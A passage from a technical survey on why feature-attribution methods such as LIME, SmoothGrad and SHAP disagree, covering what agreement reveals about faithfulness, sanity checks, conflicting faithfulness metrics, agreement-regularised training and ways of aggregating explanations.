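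Fourteen of the 25 participants had met such disagreements in their own work and described how they dealt with them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the easiest one to run. Five had no clear way of deciding. Only two proposed to measure how well each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, but that figure is 12 of these 14 people, not a share of all 25.

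## What agreement shows about faithfulness

Some researchers treat agreement between methods as a test of faithfulness. Jukić and colleagues call this "evaluation-by-agreement" and trace it to Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper on attention weights. The DFKI catalogue lists seven papers that take high agreement as a sign that the methods are converging on a reliable explanation. Counting Krishna and colleagues' paper among them seems too simple, because Schlegel and Hänsch describe it as treating disagreement as a warning while recognizing that methods that agree can still all be wrong.

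Agreement is appealing partly because many people have no better test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 24% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### The argument from independent errors

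Suppose one patch of each photograph matters most to the classifier, and LIME and SmoothGrad each select one patch. Each method is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, it selects one of ten wrong patches at random, regardless of what the other method does.

Both methods are then right on $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of photographs. They pick the same wrong patch on only $0.3^2/10 = 0.9\%$. If they agree, they are therefore right with probability $0.49/0.499 \approx 98\%$. In general, for two methods with accuracy $p$ and $m$ wrong patches, the odds that a shared answer is right are

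$$m \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

Even inaccurate methods can be reliable when they agree. With 72 patches, only one of them correct, two methods that are each right just 30% of the time would be right 93% of the time when they agree, because wrong answers rarely coincide by accident when there are many of them.

But suppose that 20% of the photographs contain something that misleads both methods in the same way. To keep each method's overall accuracy at 70%, we assume it is right on 87.5% of the other photographs, with independent errors as before. Both methods are then right on $0.8 \times 0.875^2 \approx 61\%$ of all photographs and share a wrong answer on about 20%. When they agree, they are right about 75% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 70% from using one method.

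| Per 1,000 photographs | Independent errors, each 70% right | Shared artefact, each 70% right | Independent errors, each 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name the right patch | 490 | 613 | 810 |
| Both name the same wrong patch | 9 | 201 | 1 |
| They name different patches | 501 | 186 | 189 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 98% | 75% | 99.9% |

The shared artefact raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 81% but makes each agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. The last two columns have almost the same rate of agreement, so the rate alone doesn't show whether two methods are excellent or are mediocre with a shared weakness. Correcting for chance or sampling noise doesn't help, because neither correction shows which answers were right.

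### Shared inputs and shared targets

DFKI credits the objection that methods may share biases to Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* criticizes SHAP and related methods, and describes one way a shared bias can arise. Methods that hide features often run the model on inputs that could never occur. In the paper's example, a dataset has features $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a third that is always their product. If a method keeps the first two and replaces the third, the third no longer equals their product. The model learned little about such inputs in training, but its outputs on them still affect the attribution. Painting over half the patches of a photograph creates the same problem.

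A dishonest developer can exploit an explanation method's use of artificial inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. A second method that used similar artificial inputs could be fooled in the same way. SmoothGrad is less likely to be fooled because it never covers up patches of an image, though its noisy images are also unnatural in a different way.

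The pairs of methods that agree most may be the least useful as checks on each other. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs in Krishna and colleagues' tests, but they work in nearly the same way. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad is harder to get and probably more useful as a check.

Methods can also agree because they estimate the same quantity, and that quantity can be misleading even when it is computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction, and zero for one that is relevant. To see how the first can happen, suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ or $x_2 = 1$, and 0 otherwise. At the input $(1, 0)$, the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant in the sense that no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output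 includes it. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Revealing $x_2 = 0$ first lowers it to 1/2, a change of $-1/4$, and revealing it after $x_1$ changes nothing. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average over the two orders, $-1/8$.

Two SHAP programs with unlimited computing time would agree on exactly $-1/8$. Their agreement would confirm the arithmetic but not that $x_2$ mattered. The number is defensible, since $x_2 = 0$ did make an output of 1 less likely as long as $x_1$ was unknown. But that defense depends on what an attribution should mean, which agreement between the programs can't settle.

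### Artefacts that come from the image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of an Inception network with random ones, block by block from the output down, and compared the heatmaps with the originals. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Networks trained this way could do no better than guess on new images, so a heatmap that looks the same for them as for a network trained on the true labels can't be explaining how that network recognises anything.

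Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps with random weights. Plain gradients passed both tests, and SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the labels were random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. As soon as the top layers were random, the rank correlation between its new and original maps fell to about zero when signs were included. But the correlation between absolute values stayed much higher, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. An unsigned agreement score could therefore be high because two methods trace the same outline.

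SmoothGrad has this problem too. On a tiny network with a single layer of random filters, Adebayo and colleagues found that gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all behaved like edge detectors. A filter that subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right shows why. Its weights add up to zero, so in a flat region, where the network treats all neighbouring positions alike, their contributions to a pixel's gradient cancel out. Near an edge, some positions are active and others aren't, so the contributions don't cancel. Adebayo and colleagues cautiously suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

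LIME wasn't in these tests, but it could have a related weakness. When LIME fills a patch with its mean colour, clean snow barely changes, but fur or a sharp pattern changes a lot. In the photograph of the husky in the snow, both methods might then highlight the animal instead of the snow, even though the classifier relied on the snow. This is a conjecture, but it shows how two very different methods could make the same mistake.

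The randomisation tests can only rule methods out, since a program that returned new random numbers every time would pass them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a complementary test by Kindermans and colleagues. They add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer to cancel it, so the network computes the same thing as before. A faithful attribution should stay the same. SmoothGrad's attribution does, but it changes if it is multiplied by the pixel values. Multiplying by the difference between each pixel and its fill colour instead also keeps it the same if the fill shifts by the same constant, which is another reason to prefer that way of pooling.

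### Removing pixels and retraining

In deletion tests, as in masking, the network may lose confidence only because the image looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a way around this problem, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest from the training images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, the deletions were no longer unusual.

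Plain SmoothGrad did no better in this test than a random choice of pixels, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them clearly did better. The "magnitude" switch in MONAI also squares the gradients, so anyone quoting the result needs to know which version they ran.

The result was influential, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it first seemed. *Unifying VXAI* points out that retraining measures how informative a method's chosen features are on average, not whether the explanation of any given prediction is right. The retrained network is also a different model. Suppose the original network recognised electric guitars only by the fretboard. If we delete every fretboard and retrain, the new network might learn to use the headstock and do just as well. SmoothGrad would then get a bad score even if it had correctly identified the fretboard as the feature the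 original network used. The shape of the deleted area can also affect the score, because the retrained network can learn to recognise a guitar from a guitar-shaped hole.

### When all methods choose the same word

Text models offer more direct evidence that errors aren't independent. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* compared six methods on pairs of sentences, where the model had to judge whether the first sentence implied the second. For three of the methods, including Integrated Gradients but not LIME, punctuation made up roughly 10% of the four highest-ranked tokens. Nearly every pair contained the same two full stops, which could hardly have helped the model choose an answer, so the preference for punctuation probably came from the methods. These three methods still agreed poorly with other methods, so a shared bias doesn't always produce a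 high score.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found a case in which plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all seem to be wrong. A language model was given "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It chose singular, which is correct because the subject is "fact". All three methods gave the most weight to another singular noun, "recovery".

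The error that all three methods appear to make may be the model's own. "Recovery" is the noun closest to the verb, and a model that copied the number of the closest noun would get this sentence right for the wrong reason. All three attributions would then be faithful. Ding and Koehn leave this open and suggest studying which other cues such models use. One could change "a recovery" to "several recoveries" (and "was" to "were") and see whether the prediction switches to plural. That would be much more informative than applying a fourth method.

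### What disagreement shows

Low agreement doesn't show that both methods are wrong. In the example with independent errors, the methods select different patches on 501 of 1,000 photographs, and one of them is right on 420 of those. But a user can't tell which one, and each method is right on only about 42% of the photographs where they disagree, compared with 70% of all the photographs.

Disagreement limits how accurate two methods can be on average, even if their errors aren't independent. If both methods answer the same question and only one answer can be right, then at most one method is right each time they differ. If they differ on a share $D$ of the photographs, their average accuracy can't exceed $1 - D/2$. For example, two methods that name different patches on 60% of photographs are right at most 70% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since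 two methods could agree every time and always be wrong.

LIME and SmoothGrad can both be right when they differ, because by default LIME measures the effect of masking parts of the image, while SmoothGrad measures the effect of small changes to it. But if someone presents both maps as answers to the same question, such as which patch would lower the score most if it were removed, their disagreement limits how accurate they can both be.

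### Tests of faithfulness disagree too

Faithfulness metrics also conflict with one another, so measuring faithfulness directly does not avoid disagreement. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, started with a logistic regression on synthetic data, for which they knew the correct attributions. They then shuffled a growing share of the attributions to the wrong inputs. A good metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows.

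Only one of three metrics fell steadily as more attributions were shuffled. It disturbs features in order of their supposed importance and tracks how the model's performance falls. A second metric, PGI, measures how much the prediction changes when the top $k$ features are disturbed, and it didn't fall steadily. The third, itself a kind of agreement score, compares the overall shape of one method's attributions across all cases with the shapes that other methods produce. It barely changed until half of the attributions were in the wrong place. A score that compares methods case by case would have changed sooner.

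Barr and colleagues also point out that choosing the explanation closest to the others will usually select a bad one if most of them are bad. On four real datasets, they found little consensus among the three metrics. PGI's own rankings were also inconsistent. On a dataset of spam emails, three different versions of Integrated Gradients ranked first depending on $k$, and with one kind of noise a random explanation scored better than one of the real ones.

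SmoothGrad's ranking can also depend on the test. In their first test, Ding and Koehn replaced nouns in ways that shouldn't affect a model's reasoning and checked whether the attributions stayed similar. In their second, they compared each model's attributions with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. For one older type of language model, on constructed sentences where it predicted the verb correctly, SmoothGrad came last of three methods in the first test, with a correlation of 0.48, and narrowly first in the second, with 0.45.

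Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation, and that such conflicts are not mainly measurement error. Everyone agrees that an explanation has to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but an attribution comes with no exact statement of what it means. Two of the criteria they discuss show the problem. *Sufficiency* is the loss in score when only the selected features remain, so lower is better, and *comprehensiveness* is the loss when those features are removed, so higher is better.

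Suppose a classifier gives "electric guitar" a score of 0.5 if the image shows the fretboard or the headstock, and another 0.4 if it also shows the body with its electric pickups. All three are visible, so the score is 0.9.

| Selected patch | Score with only this patch | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this patch | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fretboard | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
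| Body | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An explanation that selects the fretboard scores better on sufficiency, while one that selects the body scores better on comprehensiveness, and both measurements are correct. LIME with equal weights on all samples would give the fretboard 0.35 and the body 0.30, so it would rank the fretboard first, which passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test.

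Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in a common form to show how they differ in the altered inputs they use, what they count as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results. They think what an explanation is used for should settle these choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants see where they fell short. These purposes can justify some choices in a test and leave others open.

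This seems right, though once we specify the claim, the model either behaves that way or it doesn't. The need to specify a claim limits what agreement can show. If LIME and SmoothGrad both rank the body first, we still have to decide whether we are claiming that the score depends on the body or that the body is enough to produce it.

### An impossibility result

Some popular methods also have a theoretical limit. Many of them are *complete*, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. An example from Kumar and colleagues shows what completeness can hide. A model with one feature computes $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2.

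Every complete method that uses the same reference must also give 2, because there is only one feature, so the methods agree perfectly. But a person who wants a higher score and sees that an above-average $x$ counted in their favour may try to raise $x$ further. This would lower the score, because 2 is the maximum.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring some aspects of a model's behaviour, such as how the output responds to changes in a feature.

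The theorem doesn't cover LIME or SmoothGrad directly, since neither is complete in general. SmoothGrad gives 0 at $x = 1$, which correctly shows that the curve is flat there but doesn't show the 2 points the person gained over the average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then querying the model directly. In this example, computing $f(1.1) = 1.99$ answers the person's question without any attribution.

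### Checks to run beside an agreement score

Planting a feature is the best way to find out how often two methods are wrong together. *Unifying VXAI* describes several versions of this test. In one, researchers add a trigger to some of the training images and give those images a particular label. They should then confirm that the network relies on the trigger by adding it to new photographs and removing it again. Next, they explain the predictions with LIME and SmoothGrad and count how often both methods find the trigger, how often both highlight the same wrong patch, and how often they differ. With these counts, the first three rows of the table near the start of this section can be measured instead of assumed.

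The trigger shouldn't be too easy to find. A small symbol with sharp edges may suit both methods better than snow does, so it makes sense to plant a smooth, pale area as well. The survey also cites advice from Fan and colleagues to include only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Otherwise the network may not have used the planted feature.

A deletion test can use ordinary photographs. It compares the fall in score from masking patches that both methods rank highly with the fall from masking patches that only one method chose, and from masking random patches of similar size. If masking the agreed patches lowers the score no more than masking the others, the agreement has added nothing. LIME has an advantage because it learns from masked images, so the test should use a different fill colour from LIME's. Schlegel and Hänsch describe a measure by Bluecher and colleagues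 that can help choose this colour, which matters because fills that are unnatural for the network tend to sharply reduce its confidence whatever they cover. Running the test in reverse, by keeping only the agreed patches, is also useful because the two versions can favour different explanations.

The third check is to randomise the network's weights and recompute the agreement score, both with and without signs, on the same photographs and patches. Any agreement that remains must come from the image, the segmentation or the architecture, not from what the network learned. The random network's score is therefore a stricter chance level than shuffling. A cosine of 0.60 between LIME and SmoothGrad on the trained network would be encouraging if the random network gave 0.05, but not if it gave 0.55.

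## Training models for agreement and averaging explanations

Researchers can remove disagreement between attribution methods without first finding out which method is right. They can train the model so that the methods' attributions agree, or average the attributions into one.

### A training penalty for disagreement

Schwarzschild and colleagues made agreement part of the training. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), adds a penalty to the training loss when two attribution methods disagree:

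$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} \;-\; \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two attributions, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ is their Pearson correlation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ sets how much ranks count relative to values. The published formula has a plus sign before the second $\lambda$, but minimising that would lower the correlations, so the intended sign must be a minus. Most of the experiments used $\mu = 0.75$, and the main comparison used $\lambda = 0.5$.

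Training uses derivatives, so both explanation methods have to be differentiable. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Ranks are also hard to train on, because a small change in an attribution usually leaves them unchanged, which makes the derivative zero, and they jump when two features swap places. PEAR therefore uses *soft ranks*, decimals that change smoothly. Two features with magnitudes of 0.50 and 0.48 might get soft ranks of 1.4 and 1.6 instead of 1 and 2.

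Schwarzschild and colleagues expected this penalty to make the network more linear. They describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along a straight path to the input. If the gradient at the end of every path equals the average along it, the gradient must be constant along each path, but it can differ between paths. A network of ReLU units (which turn negative values into zero) without constant terms has this property if the paths start at zero, and it can be far from linear. The two methods can therefore agree perfectly even when the model isn't linear.

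### The gain in agreement and its cost

The experiments used small networks (three hidden layers of 100 units) on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each: Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity. On held-out California Housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two explanation methods in the loss rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%, or from 0.12 to 0.58 after correcting for chance.

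LIME and SmoothGrad disagree largely because they examine different neighbourhoods of the input. This difference matters less if the model behaves similarly in both, which may explain why the effect spread.

The table gives test accuracy. The last column is a new calculation of how much of the ordinary network's lead over logistic regression disappeared with PEAR.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | PEAR, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Share of lead lost |
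|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 1% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 51% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 15% |

Training for agreement lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points in every case. On California Housing, this loss is half of the network's accuracy advantage over logistic regression. That advantage is the reason to use a network, since people can interpret a logistic regression directly. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore treat logistic regression's accuracy as the minimum acceptable. With only the Pearson term and $\lambda = 0.5$, their network fell below that minimum on California Housing, with an accuracy of 80.3%.

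### Junk features and linearity

Methods could also agree because the training had made all their attributions meaningless. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often a method's top five features included at least one of the random ones. If the rankings were random, this would happen more than 98% of the time.

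| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4% → 25.1% | 22.6% → 21.2% | 11.8% → 9.1% |
| SHAP | 17.1% → 12.0% | 8.7% → 20.4% | 16.0% → 9.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1% → 0.1% | 0.3% → 0.9% | 6.8% → 3.1% |

These results rule out a general collapse into uninformative attributions, but they are less reassuring for California Housing, the dataset with the 56% to 79% improvement. Junk features became more common there for five of the six methods tested. The increase was about one percentage point for most of these methods, but SHAP's share of junk features more than doubled.

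The test also can't show whether a method ranks the real features correctly. A method could avoid all the junk and still put the model's least important real feature first. Junk in the top five may not be an error either, because an overfitted network may use random features. SmoothGrad's large improvement on Bank Marketing could mean that its attributions became more accurate, or that the new network stopped responding to junk.

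In another control, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether PEAR works simply by making networks more linear. They took ten random planes, each through three real data points, fitted a linear function to the network's logits on each plane, and measured the average absolute error. On Electricity, the error fell as $\lambda$ rose. It fell similarly when they trained without PEAR but with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. But weight decay hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that linearity alone isn't enough to make explanations agree.

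This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the error depends on the size of the logits. If weight decay only halved every logit, the error would halve too, even though the function would keep the same shape. SmoothGrad's attributions would also halve, leaving their rankings and correlations unchanged. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits would make this a better test. Until someone does that, greater linearity remains a plausible explanation for much of PEAR's effect.

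### A different model

PEAR doesn't show which explanation of the original network was right, because it replaces that network. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and LIME and SmoothGrad give different reasons. The lender could train a new model on which the two methods agree, but the old one refused the applicant. On California Housing, the drop in accuracy means the two networks differ on at least 1.7% of predictions, and they could reach the same prediction in different ways on many more.

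Agreement is also weaker evidence once a model has been trained for it. The argument from independent errors assumes that methods rarely give the same wrong answer, but PEAR trains the model to make two methods agree whether they are right or wrong. Agreement between methods that were not included in the loss is somewhat better evidence, though the same change to the network may have affected them too.

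PEAR is easier to defend as a way to choose a model before anyone uses it. If two networks are about equally accurate, it is reasonable to prefer the one whose explanations depend less on the choice of method. The training penalty that Jukić and colleagues used also raised agreement, although it didn't measure agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that consensus doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements with PEAR models.

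### When an average beats its parts

Averaging leaves the model alone. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, justify it by assuming that each prediction has one true explanation $E^*$. If $J$ methods give attributions $E_1, \dots, E_J$ with the average $\bar E$, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - E^* \rVert^2}_{\text{typical error of a method}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar E - E^* \rVert^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar E \rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

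The last term can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the typical method, but it can easily be worse than the best one. If two methods have unrelated errors, the squared error of their average is a quarter of the sum of their squared errors. The average therefore beats the better method only if the worse one's squared error is less than three times as large. If both methods make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it.

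Rieger and Hansen took a plain average of five gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, and ran a deletion test on five ImageNet networks. The average did at least as well as each method alone. It scored 81.1 on ResNet-101, against 77.8 for the best single method, and tied with Guided Backpropagation at 80.9 on ResNet-50.

### Choosing the weights for each prediction

A plain average gives a bad method as much weight as a good one. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) instead choose a separate set of weights for each prediction. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

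Decker and colleagues also replace the unknown true explanation with a test they can run. To measure faithfulness, they use *infidelity*. They blur a random fifth of the image, add up the attributions in that area, and compare the sum with the drop in the class score. Infidelity is the average squared difference, so lower is better. Because it is a squared error, the identity above still holds when the test replaces $E^*$, and a standard solver can find the best weights. They use 50 blurred images to choose the weights and 200 new ones to evaluate them.

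| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

On all five networks, the optimised average did better than the best single method, which did better than the plain average. The optimised average also did best on ResNet-18 when zeros or the image's mean value replaced the blur, so the weights weren't fitted only to blurring. Part of the gain may come from selecting a good method for each image rather than mixing methods, since the best method varies from image to image and some weights were close to 0 or 1. Comparing the optimised average with the best single method for each image, chosen with the same 50 blurred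 copies, would show how much mixing adds.

Combining different kinds of method helped too. For a ResNet-18 on 100 images, optimised infidelity was 2.82 for three gradient methods including SmoothGrad, 2.92 for three masking methods including LIME, and 2.76 for all six.

Decker and colleagues also optimised for robustness, measured by how much slight noise in the image changes the attribution. On ResNet-18 this change was 0.779 for SmoothGrad, 0.529 for the plain average and 0.410 for the optimised average. But robustness is a poor target by itself, since a heatmap that depended on neither the image nor the network would be perfectly robust. The most robust single method on ResNet-18, with a change of 0.483, was Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Decker and colleagues recommend optimising for faithfulness and robustness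 together by default. They also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over into the average.

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) had a more modest goal, which was mainly to avoid the worst score on complexity, faithfulness or stability. They combined the rankings of LIME, SHAP and Anchor (a method that explains predictions with rules), weighted by those three criteria. The combined ranking usually avoided the worst score, but SHAP alone was more stable on all five datasets. These comparisons used at most ten cases per dataset, so small differences are weak evidence.

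### WISCA

WISCA (Weighted Scaled Consensus Attributions) produces one list of important features for a whole model. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, combined six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not SmoothGrad. They rescale each method's attributions so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. For classifiers, they then weight each explanation of a single case by

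$$\pi(p) = 1 - 4p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted class probability. A prediction at 0.5 gets no weight, one at 0.9 gets 0.64 and one at 0.99 gets 0.96. For regression, the weight shrinks as the prediction error grows.

The tests of WISCA used six synthetic datasets in which a known formula with three or four features determined the outcome and the other features were noise. WISCA ranked the relevant features first for all the models on four of the datasets. Its attributions tended to resemble those of the best single method, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which method is best.

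The weighting may matter less than the averaging. In an earlier version, *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023) found that the plain average was already nearly perfect on four of these datasets. They also multiplied attributions by a factor for the model's accuracy, which they say helped with an inaccurate nearest-neighbour model. But the factor is the same for every feature of a given model, so it can't change the order of that model's features, and rescaling is a more likely reason for the improvement.

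The rescaling turns attributions of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 into 1, 0.5 and 0, so a feature that counted strongly against the prediction ranks below one that had no effect. Taking absolute values first would avoid this. Weighting by confidence is also questionable, because a confident prediction doesn't necessarily have a reliable explanation. In Jukić and colleagues' language models, explanation methods agreed least on the easy texts.

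The synthetic test measures whether WISCA finds the features that generated the data, which aren't always the ones the model uses. On real cervical cancer data, WISCA gave high importance to the record's ID number for two models. Banegas-Luna and colleagues note that an ID can't be the only explanation of a model. An ID is a bad basis for predicting cancer, but if those models relied on it, the attribution was faithful and revealed a serious fault in them.

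### When an average hides a difference

Training for agreement and averaging explanations work best when the methods estimate the same quantity and differ because of error. Averaging several LIME runs with different random seeds clearly fits this description. LIME and SmoothGrad usually estimate different quantities, and when they do, the assumption of one true explanation fails.

The earlier function $f = 5x_1 + x_2$ at $(0.1, 1)$ shows the problem. To average its SmoothGrad (5 and 1) and masking (0.5 and 1) attributions, we first divide each pair by its sum.

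| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Masking to zero | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Each of the original attributions measures a different quantity exactly, but their average measures neither correctly. The average also ranks $x_1$ first, even though removing $x_2$ would lower the output twice as much. A person interested in either quantity would get a more accurate answer from the method that measures it than from the average.

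Rieger and Hansen's other version of the average can make this worse. It divides each feature's average by the standard deviation between methods (plus a constant), so features the methods disagree on count for less. If SmoothGrad leaves a saturated fretboard dark and LIME marks it strongly, this version would give the fretboard less weight because the methods measure different things.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit-scoring system that averaged rescaled SHAP and LIME scores and passed the top four features to a language model, which wrote the explanation. Across the test cases, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features, while unrelated rankings of 17 features would share about six. They shared only one of their top three, and LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh. Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging such rankings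 yields one that is "not the consensus of anything". Some of the disagreement could come from the difference in cases, since they explained 100 applicants with SHAP and only 50 with LIME.

They suggest combining the sets of top features instead, with equal weight for each feature, which keeps what the methods agree on without imposing an order. For LIME and SmoothGrad, showing both maps, each labeled with what it measures, would preserve more information. If there is room for only one map, Decker and colleagues' approach at least requires choosing a test first, which the label can then describe.

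Explanations averaged over several models also need their own label. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network on the same data, explained each with its own method, and averaged the three attributions. If one model predicted the opposite class, they first reversed the signs of its attribution. The average may describe what the three models have in common, but if only the neural network is used for the decision, two thirds of the average comes from models that were not used.

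## Scoring a model against a committee of other models

An attribution averaged over several models can be a useful standard of comparison, although it explains any one of them poorly. Li and colleagues use it to identify the parts of an image that most classifiers rely on, and to test whether more accurate classifiers rely on them more.

### From heatmaps to a score

The procedure has three steps:

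1. **Form a committee.** Collect $m$ trained models for the same task.
2. **Average.** Explain every model on the same image with one method, either LIME or SmoothGrad. Normalise the $m$ attributions and average them into a *consensus* $c$.
3. **Score.** Measure how similar each model's attribution is to $c$. The average over all images is the model's committee consensus score.

If $L_{jk}$ is the attribution of feature $k$ for model $j$, the consensus and the score with LIME are

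$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L_{jk}^2}{\lVert L_j \rVert}, \qquad s_j = \frac{L_j \cdot c}{\lVert L_j\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert},$$

and with SmoothGrad they are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L_{jk} - \min(L_j)}{\max(L_j) - \min(L_j)}, \qquad s_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert L_j - c\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The LIME score is a cosine similarity. The SmoothGrad score is a *radial basis function*, which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the constant $\sigma$. (The $L_j$ in the last formula is presumably the rescaled map, because raw gradients are on a different scale from $c$.) Li and colleagues chose different functions because the number of patches varies between images and LIME's values vary much more in scale.

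Squaring the attributions in the LIME formula removes their signs, so a patch that every model counts as evidence against the class still gets a high value in the consensus. Squaring also makes the consensus more concentrated on the top patches than the attributions were. If every model on the committee had the LIME attribution of the guitar photograph in the earlier worked example (0.50, 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.05), they would agree completely, but each would score 0.86, or 0.96 if we dropped the signs first. The highest LIME score on ImageNet, 0.868, therefore doesn't mean that the model was 13% short of full agreement.

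Models with larger coefficients also have more influence on the consensus, even after normalisation. Doubling all of a model's coefficients quadruples the numerator and doubles the denominator, which doubles the model's influence. Dividing by the squared length instead would give every model equal influence.

With SmoothGrad's rescaling, a single extreme pixel can push the rest of a map towards the minimum, and the distance then depends on contrast as well as on which pixels are bright. The suggested approach for gradient methods in InterpretDL, the software library that contains the team's code, is to average absolute values, but users choose the normalisation themselves. Two users may therefore get different scores.

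### Why 0.849 and 0.038 aren't comparable

Among the five models that Li and colleagues examined most closely, DenseNet161, a 161-layer network, has the highest consensus score with both LIME (0.849) and SmoothGrad (0.038). The much lower SmoothGrad score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model hardly agrees with the committee.

The SmoothGrad score depends on $\sigma$, and the paper doesn't give its value. On a single image, a score of 0.038 means the map is about $2.6\sigma$ from the consensus. The same map would score 0.44 if $\sigma$ were twice as large, and 0.85 if it were 4.5 times as large.

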